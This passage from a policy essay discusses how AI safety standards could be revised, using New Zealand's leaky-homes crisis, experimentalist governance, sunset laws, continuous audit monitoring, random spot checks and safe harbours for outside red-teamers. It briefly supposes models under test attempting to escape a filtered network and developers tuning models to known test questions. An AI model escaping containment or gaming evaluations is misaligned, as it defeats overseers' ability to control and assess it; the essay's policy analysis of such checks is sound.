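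A Massachusetts law required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less of them and have an authorised planner certify it. Firms didn't have to carry out their plans, and the public couldn't read them. Even so, planning may have done some good. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear compared factories across the United States and found that toxic releases fell further in states with planning laws of this kind.

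One reason, Coglianese and Lazer suggest, is that a firm forced to study its own waste may discover savings it had never thought worth looking for. This applies less well to AI, because a developer's plan to isolate its tests better will probably cost money and take time. The developer therefore needs to be required to carry out the plan, and someone needs to check that it does.

### The leaky houses of New Zealand

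A rule about results seems to avoid the timing problem, because the committee doesn't have to rewrite it whenever the technology changes. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced prescriptive rules with a code, in force from January 1993, that set out how a building had to perform. Builders could use new methods if tests, expert advice or comparison with approved designs indicated that the building would meet the code. Private certifiers could compete with local councils to approve the work.

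In the mid-1990s a Mediterranean style of house became popular in New Zealand. It had no eaves, and its smooth outer cladding often sat directly on the timber frame, with no gap for water to drain away. From 1995 the timber was often untreated as well. Rain got in through cracks and joints, couldn't get out, and rotted the frames. PricewaterhouseCoopers later estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes had the problem, most likely 42,000, and that repairing those 42,000 would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

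*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) attributes leaky houses to a series of separate changes, each of which removed one of a traditional house's defences against damp. People chose the cladding and the untreated timber at different times and for different reasons, relying more on expectations than on evidence. A builder who found a leak would probably have replaced the faulty part without suspecting the whole design. Homeowners generally thought that the council's approval meant the house was watertight.

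The code required the right result, but nobody reliably checked whether houses achieved it in the years after approval. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* attributes this to weak feedback from the councils and confusion over who should identify and analyse failures. The confusion lasted, and a 2009 government review found that many designers thought meeting the code was the builder's job, while builders thought it was the council's.

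Peter May, an American political scientist, wrote about the case in 2003. In a later comparison, *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (2007), he found similar gaps in accountability in building, fire safety, food safety and nuclear power, where governments had moved from prescribing actions to regulating systems or results. He warned that such gaps can weaken regulation and let firms capture it in subtle ways.

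The courts were a poor substitute for inspection. Many of the building companies had disappeared by the time owners sued, so councils paid much of the bill. Mosley (2025), in *Policy Quarterly*, adds that legal time limits prevented some owners from suing and weakened the industry's incentive to do better. The same problem could arise with AI if a model's faults appear only after its developer has replaced it several times.

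Layton doubts that the net harm from the new rules was as large as the repair bill, because the rules may also have made building cheaper. Zuccollo and Hensen report that he put the net cost at about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 terms, and that a productivity gain of 1.8% a year would have offset it. This is a rough estimate and doesn't show that the industry made such a gain, but it is a reason not to judge a type of rule by its most famous failure. Peter Mumford, a New Zealand official, notes in his thesis *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* that the country kept rules about results when it replaced the regime in 2004, although it made them more conservative.

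### Provisional aims, reports and peer review

Mumford, in *Best Practice Regulation*, observes that governments tend to adopt a style of regulation with great optimism, become disappointed and then adopt another. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin proposed a less dramatic way to learn in *Learning from Difference* (2008), a study of the European Union. They call it experimentalist governance, and it has four steps:

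1. Central and local bodies consult the people affected and agree on broad aims, with provisional measures of progress.
2. The local bodies pursue the aims in their own ways.
3. In return for this freedom, they report their results regularly, and peers who have tried other methods review them.
4. The participants revise the aims, the measures and the procedures in the light of the reviews, and the cycle starts again.

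In a hypothetical case, a regulator and several AI developers agree that no model under test should reach an outside system. One developer disconnects its test computers completely. Another allows a filtered connection and monitors what passes through it. After six months, engineers from each company and outside assessors compare the results. The filter has let through 4 of 1,000 planted escape attempts. The disconnected computers have let none through, but a fifth of that developer's tests couldn't be run without the internet. The group then requires full disconnection for tests of hacking ability and allows the filter for the rest. It also starts measuring the share of planned tests that a developer has to skip, which nobody had thought of doing at the start.

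New Zealand took the first two steps of this cycle by setting broad aims and giving builders freedom, but hardly anyone did the third, which is to compare the results of different designs.

Sabel and Zeitlin think the method suits situations in which nobody knows the best solution and nobody can impose one. Frontier AI fits the first condition well. Getting rivals to report their failures honestly is harder. Sabel and Zeitlin's answer is to threaten them with a penalty default, a crude rule that all participants would hate and that will apply if they don't cooperate. For AI developers, it might be a ban on testing hacking skills at all. But peers who expect to be reviewed soon themselves may go easy on one another, so the reviewers should include people who have no product to sell.

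One example is the EU's law on water quality, which gave national governments until 2015 to bring rivers, lakes and coastal waters into good condition. Governments chose their own measures, compared methods and had to update their plans every six years. In 2018, the European Environment Agency reported that only about 40% of surface waters were in good ecological condition. Governments might have done worse under fixed rules, but they evidently could go through an orderly cycle of reports and revisions and still miss the goal by a wide margin.

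### What can reopen a standard

Regulators and standards bodies have several ways to revise a standard based on experience. Each needs a trigger and someone who must then act, and people can carry out any of them as a formality.

| Device | What starts it | Who must act | How it becomes routine | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review or expiry date | The calendar | The standards body or legislature | Members renew the text without studying it | Long use, mixed experience |
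| Incident trigger | A serious incident or near miss | The developer reports it, and the body reviews the rule | Firms classify events as minor, or the body corrects only the last accident | Long use, hard to test |
| Continuous monitoring | A change in the system | The auditor confirms or withdraws her conclusion | Staff ignore frequent alerts or widen the limits | Only proposed for frontier AI audits |
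| Spot audit or lottery | A random draw | An independent team | Firms perfect the files that auditors sample | Tested in other fields |
| Flaw report | An outsider's discovery | The developer fixes the flaw, and the body checks its tests | The developer blocks the one example and closes the file | Used widely in software security |

### Review dates and incident triggers

ISO, the international standards body, reviews each of its standards at least every five years, when its members vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. Five years would contain 15 doublings at AISI's faster rate. SB 53 requires a yearly review of frameworks. It also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether legislators should update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers.

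An expiry date is stronger than a review date because the standard lapses if nobody acts. After Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law in 1976, most American states set dates on which public agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended these laws, as legislators found that the reviews took a lot of time and closed few important agencies. An expired safety rule could also leave the public with no protection. A better approach would let a specific test expire but keep the duty to test, so that a developer whose test had lapsed would have to justify a new one.

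Accidents can happen between scheduled reviews, so the EU Code also lets some incidents trigger a review. But Zuccollo and Hensen found that reviews held in a crisis tend to be narrow and can undermine the rule's original purpose. For example, a committee that met after the July attack on Hugging Face might write at length about isolating test computers without addressing who may stop a test.

Triggers also miss changes that nobody thinks of as events. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, and it completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. A rule that required new tests only when a company released a new model could have missed this. The danger may also grow without any change to the model. Manheim and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, a 2023 program that linked several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps.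 Earlier checks of the model alone had not accounted for this use. They add that a model that is useless to a bioterrorist today could become useful when separate tools for designing organisms improve.

### Continuous monitoring

To catch changes like these, Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. An auditor might conclude that a chatbot is safe to sell as long as it can't run code. If the company then connects it to a tool that runs code, the conclusion lapses that day, even if the next audit is ten months away.

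Auditors would check more often where things change faster. They would examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, in periodic in-depth reviews. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, including the public service's settings and responses.

This is a proposal, and its success would depend on the thresholds the auditor set for alerts. If harmless edits trigger alerts every day, staff will stop reading them or ask for looser limits. The company also supplies the data, so an auditor could test the monitoring by asking the company to make an unannounced change, known only to one or two managers, and checking whether the software reports it.

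Monitoring keeps the audit current but does not necessarily improve the standard. If the same assumption fails at four companies in a year, it was probably a bad one to rely on, so the standards body should hear about it.

### Spot audits and lotteries

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes random checks of research claims, which companies often cite as evidence of safety. Journals and funders would pick some papers at random after acceptance and check that the promised data and code exist and match the paper. An independent team would try to reproduce or break a fixed share, chosen by lottery, of the claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk or that a system is fit for release. Anyone could also report an error on a public page, where the authors' response would stay visible.

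AI alignment research could use more outside checking. In a pilot, Navaie read ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Navaie coded the papers alone and the sample is tiny, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is only 28%.

How much random checks catch depends on how common faults are. Suppose a developer makes 40 safety claims a year and an outside team picks four at random to check thoroughly.

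| False claims among the 40 | Chance that the team checks at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 70% |

Checking claims at random is a good way to expose a careless company, but it will often miss the one false claim that matters most. Regulators would do better to check every claim a release depends on and a random sample of the rest.

Navaie expects a lottery to stop laboratories from avoiding checks by presenting their strongest claims as minor ones. This seems doubtful, because the lottery covers only claims in the upper categories, so a laboratory could keep a claim out of the draw by wording it modestly. Navaie acknowledges that a rich organisation might produce convincing records that lack substance, and calls the scheme a well-specified proposal, not a validated intervention.

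Random inspection has a much better record outside AI. California's workplace safety agency chooses some of the firms it inspects in dangerous industries at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. They reported in *Science* in 2012 that injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected firms and that the cost of injuries was 26% lower. Brazil's federal government used a public lottery to choose which towns' spending to audit. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2018) estimated that an audit reduced later corruption by 8%.

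Together with the re-checks in Gujarat, these studies are good evidence that random checks can change behaviour as well as paperwork. But choosing AI claims to check by lottery would, as in Gujarat, require findings that a second team can check and officials who can impose penalties.

### Flaw reports from outsiders

Many flaws are discovered only when someone outside the company tries something unusual. But a researcher who tests a chatbot by asking for forbidden material may break its terms of service, and the company could close her account or sue her. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks companies to promise a legal safe harbour, which means not suing people who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. It also asks for a technical safe harbour, which means not suspending their accounts for the same work.

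*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI models. Researchers would report flaws in a standard form, companies would accept reports about any kind of flaw, and a coordinating centre would pass reports on to everyone affected. The centre matters because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others. If the finder tells only one company, its competitors' customers remain exposed.

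Software companies have worked with outside testers for decades. In its first public trial of the practice, in 2016, the US Defense Department invited about 1,400 hackers to examine some of its websites, and they found 138 genuine flaws. AI companies were slower to seek outside testing of what their models say and do. When OpenAI began offering rewards for security bugs in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of model answers. Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 offered rewards for prompts that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, but only to participants they had selected, and OpenAI required a non-disclosure agreement. These schemes offer little to an outsider who finds a different kind of flaw.

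The law partly protects researchers. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on AI bias and other harmful outputs, partly because the obstacles came from companies' terms of service rather than the copyright rule in question.

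Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models and publish the results, provided the evaluators meet certain conditions. The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But the promise protects evaluators to whom the developer has given access, and the developer writes the criteria for choosing them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still calling on governments and companies to create targeted safe harbours. These would protect only testers who follow good practice, so that nobody could use research as an excuse for causing damage.

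A company can easily treat a flaw report as routine, thanking the researcher, blocking her exact prompt and closing the file while a slightly different prompt still works. Even a thorough repair helps only that company's users. To improve the standard, someone also has to ask why the required tests missed the flaw, and none of these promises obliges anyone to ask.

### Too much revision

All these devices make standards easier to change, but developers may put off expensive safety work if they can't tell which rules will apply next year. Zuccollo and Hensen raise a similar worry about New Zealand's return to stricter building rules, which could have wasted investments that firms had made under the looser ones.

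Frequent changes also make results hard to compare. Suppose a model scores 70 on a safety test in March, the standards body makes the test harder in June, and the company's next model scores 60 on the new version. Nobody can tell from these two scores whether the new model is less safe. If the assessor also gives the harder test to the old model and it scores 50, the new model is probably safer.

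AISI gives every model the same limit of 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, on its hacking tasks so that it can compare models from different years. It admits that this limit understates what recent models can do, and it allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks on company networks. A standard could likewise include a small set of old tests for comparison and base release decisions on new ones. The standards body would have to keep some of the old questions secret, or developers would tune their models to them.

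The greater danger is that a company uses revision to escape a promise. Readers might notice little of this, since safety frameworks have been revised without announcement. One remedy is to let a developer strengthen a commitment at once but weaken it only after 90 days and with the approval of someone outside the company. During those 90 days, outsiders could compare the stated reason for the change with the test results.

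Such a rule might make a developer hesitate to make a strict promise that it couldn't easily withdraw, and it would keep a useless test in place for another three months. The outside approver would also need the power to let a developer drop a bad rule quickly when the evidence against it is strong. No AI regulator has tried this, but SB 53 and the EU Code already make developers explain many of their changes, so a regulator would mainly have to require the explanation before the change instead of after.
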